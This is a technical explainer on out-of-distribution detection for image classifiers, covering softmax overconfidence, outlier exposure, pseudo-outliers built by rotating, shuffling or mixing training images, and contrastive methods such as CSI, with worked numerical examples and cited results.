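# Pseudo-outliers made by transforming or mixing in-distribution training data

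## What is a pseudo-outlier, and why make one from the training data?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its makers usually assume that every future picture will come from the same source as the training pictures. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. It often fails in practice. For example, a network that sorts photographs into dogs, cats and trucks may receive a photograph of a teapot. Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that aims to identify such inputs, so that the system can decline to answer or pass the picture to a person. Images of the known classes are in-distribution (ID). Images from any other source are out-of-distribution (OOD), which here mostly means images of classes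 the network never learned.

A training set of images of dogs, cats and trucks has no examples outside those classes. A pseudo-outlier is a training image altered or blended to stand in for a novel input during training.

### Why the top probability can be high on an unfamiliar image

The network first computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the K logits z(1), …, z(K) into probabilities:

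p(c) = exp(z(c)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

These always add up to 1, so the teapot's probability is divided among dog, cat and truck, with no share left for "none of these". An even split of a third each would at least show that the network has no basis for choosing. But exponentials grow fast, so small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first from 2 to 4 increases its probability to 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

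Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Developers compute it on ID images only, so training doesn't directly control how the network behaves on other inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result for the common networks built from piecewise linear parts. If almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger constant, the network eventually behaves as a single linear function along that line, the gaps between its logits keep growing, and the probability of one class tends to 1. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't directly cover images, but they also measured high confidence on images from other datasets. Their ordinary network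 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, had a mean top probability of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes.

Dietterich and Guyer's "familiarity hypothesis" offers another explanation for why networks mistake look-alikes for known classes. It holds that networks detect novelty mainly through the absence of familiar features and hardly at all through the presence of new ones. A wolf has fur, a muzzle and pointed ears, as a dog does. If the hypothesis is right, the network gives "dog" a high probability because few familiar features are missing. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports experiments that support the hypothesis. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, still describe existing methods as dependent on the absence of familiar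 features.

### From a score to a refusal

Even so, the top probability is useful because it tends to be lower on OOD images than on ID ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using it as a detector, called maximum softmax probability. The outlier score S(x) is the negative of the top probability, and the system abstains when S(x) reaches a threshold.

Suppose the top probability is 0.95 for eighteen of twenty ID test images, 0.60 for another and 0.52 for the last. A cutoff of 0.60 accepts nineteen of the twenty, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 95%. Suppose also that ten novel images have top probabilities of 0.97, 0.91, 0.84, 0.72, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.51, 0.45 and 0.38. The same cutoff accepts six and rejects four. The true negative rate (TNR) at 95% TPR is the share of OOD inputs rejected at this cutoff, which is 40%. Many papers report the complement, FPR95, which is 60% here.

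AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random ID input, so 50% is chance. The example has 200 such pairs, and in 169 of them the novel image has the lower top probability, which makes the AUROC 84.5%. This is fairly high, even though the detector accepts six in ten novel images. Real detectors show the same gap. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues reached an AUROC of 85% against house numbers but accepted 78% of the house-number images at 95% TPR.

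FPR95 values are not always comparable across papers, because some authors count outliers as the positive class. Their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. AUROC is the same under either convention.

The difficulty of the task depends on the novel images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, divides them into two groups. For a CIFAR-10 model, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show individual objects. The far-OOD sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, which differ from CIFAR-10 in both content and low-level statistics. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same grouping. The grouping is partly a convention. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation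 and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measured distances between the datasets and put house numbers in a middle group. Far-OOD images are also not always easier to detect. With maximum softmax probability, Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model scored an AUROC of 88.0% on near-OOD and 90.7% on far-OOD, but their CIFAR-100 model scored 80.3% on near-OOD and 77.8% on far-OOD.

### Outlier exposure, and the trouble with real outliers

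If ordinary training leaves the network's behaviour on unfamiliar images to chance, the obvious remedy is to train on some. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did so by adding a second term to the loss:

loss = average over ID images of [−log p(y)] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/K) × (log p(1) + … + log p(K))]

y is the correct class and λ sets the weight of the second term; they used 0.5 for images. The second term is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's output, and it is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. With ten classes and natural logarithms, that minimum is about 2.30. If the network instead puts 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others, the term is 4.15. Training therefore pushes the top probability on outliers down towards 1/K. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022)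 derived the ideal classifier for this loss in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. Ten epochs of fine-tuning raised the average AUROC over eight unseen kinds of outlier from 89.3% to 97.8%, while classification error rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case, the average AUROC rose from 87.9% to 93.3%.

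These gains are large, but the conditions were favorable. As Zhang and colleagues point out, both CIFAR datasets are subsets of Tiny Images, so the outliers matched the training images in source and format. Few projects have a collection like that, and MIT withdrew Tiny Images in 2020 over derogatory category names and offensive images (The Next Web, 2020). *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) describes attempts to train detectors on other datasets, none of which matched the originals. Researchers now often use a cleaned subset of 300,000 images from Tiny Images, as *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) does.

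Assembling a new outlier training set takes work because its classes must not overlap with the training classes or the test outliers. To build one for CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues started with 800 ImageNet categories and had to remove 203. They offer none for the full thousand-class ImageNet, partly because they struggled to find images that didn't overlap with the test outliers. Nobody can download scans of a disease that no doctor has yet described, and Bitterwolf and colleagues use a similar case to explain why near-OOD detection matters.

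Even when an auxiliary set is available, the method assumes that its images represent the real outliers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes this assumption and adds that detection with no assumptions is provably impossible. But this particular assumption can fail. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when the outliers came from CIFAR-10. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a 200-class version of ImageNet, exposure to images from the other 800 classes raised near-OOD AUROC from 83.3% to 84.8% but lowered far-OOD AUROC from 90.1% to 89.0%. A mismatch in format also does harm. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues got better detectors after they preprocessed the outliers to resemble the training text. Without that step, they suggest, a network may find easy cues that separate the two sources. Such shortcuts solve the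 training task but don't carry over to real novel inputs.

Altered training images avoid several of these difficulties. They take almost no effort to make, require no second dataset, and start with the same camera, resolution and colours as the ID images. But the alteration can leave a trace of its own, which a model can again use as a shortcut.

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes other methods that create outliers without making images, by sampling artificial points from sparse regions of the network's internal representation. A generative network can also produce outlier images from scratch. Hendrycks and colleagues, who had already failed with noisy copies of training images, tested this on CIFAR-10. AUROC rose from 88.1% to 89.6%, and subsequent exposure to real outliers raised it to 97.2%. That figure is hard to beat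 when a good set of real outliers is available.

### Four things to do to a picture of a dog

Take one CIFAR-10 training image, a brown dog standing on a lawn. Researchers have four main ways of turning it into a pseudo-outlier.

One way to make a pseudo-outlier is to change the geometry of a training image, for example by rotating it 90 degrees or by cutting it into sixteen tiles and shuffling them (a "jigsaw"). In a photo of an animal on grass, the fur is still brown and the grass still green, but the arrangement is wrong. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* (2022) recommends negatives that keep most low-level features of the training images but change their high-level meaning, such as images rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. An alteration that moves an image away from the training distribution is called a shifting transformation.

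Researchers can corrupt a training image with noise, blur or an elastic warp, at a chosen severity. In a corrupted photo of a dog, the dog keeps its place and posture but loses detail. A robust classifier should still recognise a slightly blurry dog, and Zhang and colleagues' benchmark counts blurry dogs as ID. So a corrupted image can serve as an outlier only past some severity, if at all.

A third option is to combine the dog photo with another training image, such as one of a truck. Mixup averages the two images pixel by pixel, so the result looks like a double exposure. CutMix pastes a rectangle of the truck image over part of the dog image. Both methods produce an image that has features of two known classes but isn't a normal photograph of either.

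Finally, they can distort the main object in an image, such as a dog, and keep the background, such as a lawn. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025) locates what it calls the core of the image and distorts it heavily. It then applies mild alterations to both the ID images and the new outliers, so that small changes in conditions don't determine whether an image is classified as an outlier. Because the outlier keeps the original's background, a network can't use the grass to tell the two apart.

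Hendrycks and colleagues already used three of these four, in a minor role, in the original work on outlier exposure. They averaged pairs of training images, shuffled tiles and added speckle noise to make validation outliers, which they used to choose settings such as λ.

### Outside the known classes, but not far outside

All four methods assume that the data source could not have produced any of the altered images. *Negative Data Augmentation* (Sinha, Ayush and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption most clearly. The altered images should also lie close to the real data, because only nearby images carry information about where the boundary runs. Random noise lies outside the real data but not close to it. Sinha and colleagues favour alterations that preserve local detail and break global structure, since convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, handle textures well and overall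 layout less well.

Their experiments show what happens when the first requirement isn't met. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 and measured its output with the Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better. The plain generator scored 18.6. Using jigsaw images as examples of what to avoid improved the score to 12.6. Using mirror images instead worsened it to 124.3, because a mirrored photo of a dog is still a normal photo of a dog. These experiments tested image generation, not OOD detection, but it would be the same mistake to train a classifier to treat mirror images as outliers.

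Hein and colleagues provide evidence for the second requirement. They trained their CIFAR-10 network towards uniform output on smoothed noise images. They made half of these images by randomly permuting the pixels of training images, which makes them early examples of pseudo-outliers, though they look nothing like real objects. With this training, the mean top probability fell from 0.80 to 0.33 on house numbers, a far-OOD set, but only from 0.764 to 0.761 on CIFAR-100, which contains novel objects that resemble the known ones.

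These two demands conflict, and the right balance depends on the class. *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2024) gives the example that a bottle may still look normal after a rotation, whereas a car does not. The dog on the lawn would probably look abnormal too, though dogs do lie on their sides and roll over. If a rotated copy still looks like an ordinary photograph of a dog, the outlier term trains the classifier to withhold its answer on a class it should recognise.

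## What does training against pseudo-outliers teach in principle?

Training on the photograph of the dog turned on its side requires a target, which is the output the classifier should learn to give for it. Outlier exposure uses a uniform target, which for ten classes is a probability of 0.1 each. Other methods use different targets, so a perfectly trained classifier would behave differently.

### What should the output be for a dog on its side?

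One alternative to the uniform target is a reject class. The developer adds an output for "none of these" and trains the network to put all the probability there for pseudo-outliers. The outlier score is usually the probability of this extra class, though the top probability among the known classes also works.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which only the reject class succeeds. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin from a photo of one side. The national side identifies the country, but the common side is the same for all K countries, so the best prediction for it is a probability of 1/K for each. Training with poker chips as outliers and a uniform target teaches the network to predict 1/K for the chips too. No threshold on the top probability can then separate chips from coins showing the common side. A reject class can, because its probability is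 near 1 for the chip and near 0 for either side of the coin.

The same confusion occurs in ordinary photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, looked at ImageNet pictures that contain several labelled objects. These pictures are ID, but classifiers are unsure which label to give them. Uncertainty scores separated them from images of novel classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

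A "not this class" label constrains the network less. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data*, mix a training image with images of other classes and teach the network that the result no longer belongs to the original class. For a blended dog, the penalty is −log(1 − p(dog)). It is 3.91 when the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.98, but falls to zero if the network gives "cat" a probability of 1. The label therefore guarantees low confidence only if the network sees similar-looking blends with many different forbidden classes. If all ten classes are forbidden equally often, the average penalty is again lowest when each class gets a probability of 0.1.

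The last option is a soft label, which spreads the probability unevenly. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that a uniform target discards useful information. If the known classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus is an outlier, but it is more like a truck than a cat. They divide the network's logits for the outlier by a temperature T greater than 1 and use the resulting probabilities as the target. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the network's probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At T = 4, the target is 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20, and the target approaches a uniform split as T grows. The network learns T during training.

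With real outliers, this lowered FPR95 relative to outlier exposure by 2.40% on near-OOD and 2.51% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, and by 0.64% and 9.11% for CIFAR-100. Wan and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gap between the average scores of ID images and outliers, and show that squeezing the outlier logits too close together lowers this bound. Lowering an upper bound does not necessarily shrink the gap itself, so the case for soft labels rests mainly on the experiments. Soft labels are also attractive for pseudo-outliers because they can depend on how badly a corruption has damaged the image.

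The choice between a uniform target and a reject class seems to matter little in practice. Across five combinations of training set and real outliers, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured a mean FPR95 of 60.8% for ordinary classifiers, 19.5% for the uniform target and 19.3% for the reject class. The choice of outliers matters much more, for reasons that follow from the mathematics of the uniform target.

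### The ideal classifier compares two densities

Let p_in(x) be the density of training images at an image x, which is roughly how often images like x turn up in the training data. Let p_po(x) be the density of pseudo-outliers there. p(k|x) is the true probability of class k for a training image that looks like x, and f_k(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to that class. In expectation, x contributes this much to the outlier exposure loss, where Σ means a sum over the K classes:

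p_in(x) × [−Σ p(k|x) log f_k(x)] + λ p_po(x) × [−Σ (1/K) log f_k(x)]

Both parts contain log f_k(x), so they combine into a single sum:

−Σ a_k log f_k(x), where a_k = p_in(x)p(k|x) + λp_po(x)/K

The outputs must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a sliver of probability from one class to another cannot reduce the loss, which means that a_k / f_k(x) has the same value for every class. Each f_k(x) is therefore proportional to a_k. Dividing by the sum of all the a_k, which is p_in(x) + λp_po(x), gives the ideal output:

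f_k(x) = [p_in(x)p(k|x) + λp_po(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λp_po(x)]

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove the same result in a slightly different form. They write p(i|x) for the probability that x came from the training images rather than the outliers, which here is p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λp_po(x)]. The ideal output is then a weighted average of the ordinary classifier's output, with weight p(i|x), and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − p(i|x).

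With K = 10 and λ = 0.5, consider an image that would be a dog with probability 0.98 if it came from the training data. If no pseudo-outlier looks like it, the classifier's confidence stays at 0.98. If pseudo-outliers are twice as dense as training images at that point, the confidence is (0.98 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.54. If they are twenty times as dense, it is (0.98 + 1) / 11 = 0.18, and it can never fall below 0.10 however dense they are.

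The formula depends only on the ratio of the two densities. A dog photographed from a very strange angle, a thousand times rarer in the training data than a typical dog, still gets 0.98 as long as no pseudo-outlier resembles it. So the ideal classifier estimates whether an image came from the training data or from the developer's altered versions of it, not how familiar the image is.

The formula also quantifies the harm from a badly chosen alteration. Mirror images look just like training images, so the ratio is about 1 everywhere, and confidence on ordinary dogs drops to 0.69 without any improvement in detection. In *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues observed this kind of harm with images from a generative network. FPR95 got worse as more of the supposed outliers still showed a known class. They also give conditions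 that guarantee artificial outliers lie outside the known classes in the network's feature space. Such outliers are safe to train on, but they may not resemble the novel inputs that the classifier will receive later.

### Most novel images appear in neither collection

Most novel inputs have zero density under both the training data and the pseudo-outliers. An upright photograph of a teapot, for example, is not among the training images, and no rotation of a dog or blend of a dog and a truck produces one. The formula gives 0/0 for the teapot. Because the teapot has no weight in the loss, the loss is the same whatever the model outputs for it, including a probability of 1 for "dog".

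One solution is to choose outliers that could, in principle, be any image. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*. A detector learns from healthy patients and from sick patients with high blood pressure. Very low blood pressure is rare in the healthy group but even rarer in the sick group, so the detector classifies a new patient who has it as healthy. Adding artificial anomalies spread evenly over the whole range fixes this, because the density of anomalies is then above zero everywhere.

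Lau and colleagues also prove that a suitable neural network trained this way approaches the ideal detector as the data grow. But the guaranteed rate depends heavily on d, the number of values that describe an input. If the theorem's two constants for smoothness and noise are both set to 1 and a logarithmic factor is ignored, halving the error bound takes 4 times as much data when d = 1. For CIFAR images, which have 3,072 pixel values each, it would take roughly 10^463 times as much. Results on real data are often better than such a bound guarantees. In Lau and colleagues' experiments, adding evenly spread anomalies to the training data improved a plain classifier on 19 of 24 unseen types of anomaly. For images, however, they used 1,024 features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels.

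Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator, a network that classifies inputs as in- or out-of-distribution, to separate CIFAR-10 images from uniform random noise using raw pixels. Uniform noise can in theory produce any image, so the optimal discriminator is defined for every possible input, but in any realistic training time the noise never produces a recognizable object. The discriminator's loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs, and it reached an AUROC of 100% on noise. On seven other test sets it averaged 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing. When they replaced the noise with pseudo-outliers, made by randomly changing 10% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, the average over the same seven sets was still only about 53%, with 47% on CIFAR-100.

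### "Upright", or "familiar and upright"?

A small example shows how a detector can do perfectly in training and still be useless. Sort images by whether their content is familiar or novel, and by whether they are upright or rotated. Training with rotated copies covers only the familiar half. Two rules fit it:

| Image | Role in training | "Is it upright?" | "Is it familiar and upright?" |
|---|---|---|---|
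| Familiar, upright | ID image | accept | accept |
| Familiar, rotated | pseudo-outlier | reject | reject |
| Novel, upright | absent | accept | reject |
| Novel, rotated | absent | reject | reject |

The rules "Is it upright?" and "Is it familiar and upright?" both make no mistakes on the training data and have the same loss. The test that matters is separating familiar upright images from novel upright ones. The first rule gets an AUROC of 50% on this test, because it gives all these images the same score and a tie counts as half, while the second gets 100%. The loss does not rule out a detector that gets 0% because it rates novel upright images as slightly more in-distribution than familiar ones.

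The 50% applies to a score that only separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. A classifier trained with the uniform target can do better. If it has learned only to check for uprightness, p(i|x) is 1 for every upright image, so its confidence on those images is the same as an ordinary classifier's, which is already a fair detector. The extra training is wasted in that case, but it doesn't ruin detection.

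Bitterwolf and colleagues saw almost exactly this when they used house numbers as the only outliers for CIFAR-10. Telling the two apart is easy and has little bearing on other images. Their in-or-out score had an AUROC of 100% on house numbers but 55.2% on CIFAR-100. A classifier trained on the same outliers with the uniform target reached 88.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.8% for a classifier trained without outliers. The AUROC of a method that uses pseudo-outliers is therefore better compared with that of an ordinary classifier than with 50%.

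### Would more kinds of outlier rule out the wrong answer?

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about the problem in the table in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*. Many detectors fit the training images and the training outliers equally well. The paper's bound on a detector's error includes a term for the worst of these detectors, measured by how often it disagrees with the ideal detector on real inputs. New kinds of outlier can shrink this term by ruling out some of the detectors, but further training on the same outliers cannot. In an artificial two-dimensional problem, a detector trained on outliers from 10 clusters recognised only some of the outlying region, and one trained on outliers from 1,000 clusters did better.

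The theorem compares upper bounds, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular detector will improve. It also assumes that the added outliers belong to new semantic groups, and altered training images may not. Suppose a developer adds shuffled dogs to the rotated dogs used as pseudo-outliers. A shuffled dog can be upright, so the detector can no longer separate the training data by checking whether an image is upright. It can still do so by checking whether an image is unaltered, however many alterations the developer adds, but a detector that relies on this check will also accept an unaltered picture of a teapot. Variety among pseudo-outliers removes shortcuts tied to one transformation, but not this one. Real outliers from another dataset are better at removing it, since many of them are unaltered pictures of unfamiliar things.

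Even so, training on real outliers has limits. Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers in the reject class. It learned to reject bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also took a network trained on ImageNet and kept only the 32 feature directions most useful for detecting one set of novel images. Detection improved on that set but got much worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. They conclude that a reject class works only when the training outliers represent the outliers that will come later. That seems too strong as a general rule, because large and varied outlier sets helped a lot in the experiments of Bitterwolf and colleagues, but it is a fair warning about narrow sets, such as rotated copies of ten classes.

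### What decides between the rules

The loss does not distinguish between learning "unaltered" and learning "familiar and unaltered", so which one a network learns depends on which features are easiest to learn. For example, a network could tell whether a dog photo is upright by checking that the sky is bright at the top and the ground dark at the bottom. That cue works equally well for a teapot on a garden table, so the network would accept the teapot too. A network that instead checks that the head is above the legs has to recognise heads and legs. A teapot has neither, so its score may well drop, and only this second network has learned something that carries over to real outliers.

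A network trained against pseudo-outliers tends to learn easy cues when they exist. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that resizing the outliers with a different interpolation method from the ID images is enough for the discriminator to reach 100% accuracy in training yet fail on the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly attribute their own failure with noisy images to the classifier quickly memorising the statistical pattern of the noise. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the same tendency in outlier exposure generally, where models overfit to differences between datasets that are unrelated to what the images show. Once such a cue has brought the loss close to zero, further training does little to make the network learn harder ones.

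Adding a second task can change which features a discriminator can use. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained their discriminator alone on real outliers, it reached an AUROC of 58.6% at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. With the same outliers, the AUROC rose to 68.3% when the discriminator shared most of its layers with a network learning to classify the ten known classes, because the shared layers also had to represent features that distinguish those classes. This is still far below the 89.6% that an ordinary classifier reached using only its top probability, so the discriminator still relied largely on other cues. Contrastive training goes further, because it makes the network distinguish individual images as well as their orientations.

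## Why does it help to treat rotated or shuffled copies as different?

The first work on rotated copies did not treat them as outliers. In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) trained a network only to recognise how an image had been altered. A network trained this way on dogs can tell when a dog is upside down, but it does poorly on a teapot, which shows that the teapot is unlike the training images.

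### Which way up is it?

Golan and El-Yaniv made 72 versions of every training image by combining two mirror states, nine shifts and four rotations, and trained a network to identify the version. To score a new image, they made the same 72 versions of it and averaged the probabilities the network gave to the correct answers. Their final score compares the network's whole output with its typical output on training images, but it performed only slightly better than this average.

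A network trained to recognise only the four rotations might give the correct angle probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96 for the four copies of a new dog photo, and 0.70, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.35 for the copies of a teapot. The averages are 0.975 and 0.50, so the method treats the teapot as less familiar. If the dog photo is already on its side, the network misjudges all four copies by a quarter turn, and the average drops close to zero. The method therefore rejects rotated photos even though nobody labelled them as outliers.

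Researchers often test such methods on one class at a time. For example, they train the network on the dogs in CIFAR-10, then measure how well it separates new dogs from images of the other nine classes. They repeat this for each class and average the ten AUROCs. Golan and El-Yaniv's method averaged 86.0%, compared with 64.8% for their best baseline.

They also tested this reasoning on handwritten digits, using only each image and its mirror image. A network trained on 3s separated them from 8s with an AUROC of 95.7%, but one trained on 8s separated them from 3s with an AUROC of only 64.6%. An 8 looks much the same in a mirror, so the network could learn almost nothing from telling the two versions apart. Shifting the 8s by seven pixels instead of mirroring them raised the AUROC to 91.9%. An alteration is useful only if the network can recognise it on familiar images but has trouble recognising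 it on novel ones.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, explain the benefit with a picture of a zebra. A network may be able to name the animal from its stripes alone, but to tell whether it is upside down, the network has to represent the animal's shape. They gave an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier a second output layer that predicts rotation from the same internal features. An image's outlier score is higher when the class probabilities are closer to uniform and when the network is worse at predicting the image's four rotations.

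The mean AUROC over eight kinds of outlier rose from 91.4% to 96.2%, and most of the gain came from far-OOD images. FPR95 on house numbers fell from 25.7% to 2.7%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell only from 45.9% to 44.9%, although AUROC rose from 87.2% to 90.9%.

In the one-class test, Hendrycks and colleagues got 83.3% by training a network to predict rotations alone and 90.1% by adding small shifts. A network trained to separate the one class from real outliers in Tiny Images reached 87.3%, so predicting both rotations and shifts worked better than training on a large outlier collection. Combining the two kinds of training raised the result to 95.6%.

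### An object can be unfamiliar and easy to turn upright

Predicting an image's rotation fails to detect novelty when the novel image has an obvious top and bottom. In *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a rotation classifier on faces without glasses and tested it on faces with glasses. Its AUROC was 51.4%, about chance, because a face's rotation is as easy to predict with glasses as without.

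The network's internal features still held useful information about the glasses. Sohn and colleagues kept the same network but ignored its angle predictions and measured how densely the training images surround a new image in the network's feature space. This raised the AUROC to 77.4% on the faces and from 86.8% to 89.3% on one-class CIFAR-10, so the network learns more from rotation prediction than its angle predictions show.

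They also drew heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each score. With cats and dogs, the rotation classifier sometimes relied on a human face in the background, which is a good cue for which way is up but is irrelevant to whether the animal is familiar.

### CSI gives each rotated copy its own identity

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), short for "contrasting shifted instances", combined rotation prediction with contrastive learning. Contrastive learning compares whole images and trains a network to tell individual images apart without class labels.

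Contrastive learning starts with a batch of training images and makes two random "views" of each by cropping it, mirroring it and changing its colours. The network turns every view into a vector, z. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The loss for one view is:

loss = −log { exp(s₊/τ) / [exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ)] }

Here s₊ is a view's similarity to the other view of the same image, and the s₋ are its similarities to the views of all other images in the batch, called its "negatives". The temperature τ, which Tack and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how strongly the most similar negatives count. The loss pulls the two views of an image together and pushes different images apart.

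CSI treats a rotated copy of a photograph as a different image. Using rotation as another way of making views would instead teach the network to ignore it, and earlier experiments had found that this can make the features worse for classification. In CSI, every photograph enters the batch four times, once at each angle. A view of the sideways dog is paired with another view of the sideways dog, and the upright dog is among its negatives.

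Suppose that in a small batch, a view of the upright dog has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of three negatives. The loss is 0.47. If the rotated dog is added as a fourth negative, its similarity might be 0.8, because it has the same fur, colours and lawn. The loss then rises to 0.89. The rotated copy has more influence on the training than any other negative, and the network can lower the copy's similarity only by finding something that differs between the two pictures. Once that similarity is down to 0.1, the loss is 0.59.

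CSI also keeps the older task of predicting each view's rotation. It uses an extra linear layer for this, and the layer's cross-entropy loss has the same weight as the contrastive loss.

### How CSI scores a new image

The basic score multiplies two quantities:

s(x) = [largest cosine similarity between z(x) and any training image's vector] × [length of z(x)]

A high value means the image is familiar, so the outlier score is its negative. The similarity term helps because a novel image should lie far from all the training images. The length term is more surprising, because the contrastive loss uses only the directions of the vectors. Tack and colleagues found that training nonetheless makes the vectors of ID images longer than those of OOD images. They suspect that lengthening the vectors is an easy way for the network to shrink the relative distance between two views. In the one-class CIFAR-10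 test, with scores summed over rotations, length alone gave a higher AUROC (92.7%) than similarity alone (90.1%), and their product gave 93.3%.

The full score compares the new image, rotated to each of the four angles, with training images rotated to the same angle. It divides each result by its average over the training images so that no one angle dominates. It then adds the rotation layer's output for the correct angle, scaled the same way, and averages everything over random views. A novel object can stand out because it is far from the training images at some angle, or because the network predicts the wrong angle.

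### The results, and which parts produced them

In the one-class CIFAR-10 test, CSI reached an AUROC of 94.3%. The best earlier method, a network by Hendrycks and colleagues that predicts rotations and shifts, reached 90.1%. The gains were larger on harder data. AUROC rose from 79.8% to 89.6% on CIFAR-100 grouped into twenty broad classes, and from 85.7% to 91.6% on thirty ImageNet classes.

Some pairs of classes score well below these averages. A CSI model trained on cats separates them from dogs with an AUROC of 67.0%, and one trained on deer separates them from horses with 69.0%. Oddly, a model trained on dogs separates them from cats much better, with 90.3%.

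When class labels are available, CSI gives every image a joint label that combines its class and rotation. CIFAR-10 then has forty labels instead of ten, such as "dog, upright" and "dog, turned 90 degrees". The contrastive loss pulls together images that share a joint label and pushes the others apart. After training, a linear classifier learns to predict the joint labels. To classify a new image, the method rotates it to each of the four angles, takes the ten class logits for that angle, averages them across angles and applies the softmax. The highest probability is then used as the detection score, as usual.

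| Training on labelled CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 93.0% | 85.8% | 88.6% |
| Contrastive, no rotated copies | 93.8% | 88.6% | 97.3% |
| CSI, upright image only | 94.8% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CSI, averaged over four angles | 96.1% | 92.2% | 97.9% |

Contrastive learning accounts for nearly all of the improvement on house numbers, but the rotated copies account for more than half of the improvement on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case. Accuracy on the known classes also rose, so pushing rotated copies away did not harm classification.

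Tack and colleagues also tested how much each part of the unlabelled version contributes, again on one-class CIFAR-10. Contrastive learning without shifted copies gave 87.9%. Using the copies as negatives raised this to 91.6%, and adding the rotation layer raised it to 94.3%. The rotation layer without contrastive training gave only 88.6%.

They then tried other alterations and compared two ways of using each one. The network could learn either to ignore the alteration, by pulling altered copies towards the original, or to treat altered copies as different.

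| Alteration | Copies pulled together | Copies pushed apart |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled patches | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Blur | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Cutout (a blanked-out square) | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Sobel filter (edges only) | 85.0% | 88.3% |

The baseline for all of these figures is 87.9%, from the version without shifted copies. Rotation and shuffling help most when the network separates the copies and hurt most when it merges them. A network that learns to ignore the layout of an image loses much of what it needs to recognise a novel object.

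Part of CSI's advantage comes from how it scores images. When Tack and colleagues used the fully trained network to score each test image once, upright, with the basic score, AUROC was 91.3%. That is 3.4 points above the version without shifted copies, so the training had also changed the features. The remaining 3 points came from rotating the test images, using the rotation layer and averaging over more views.

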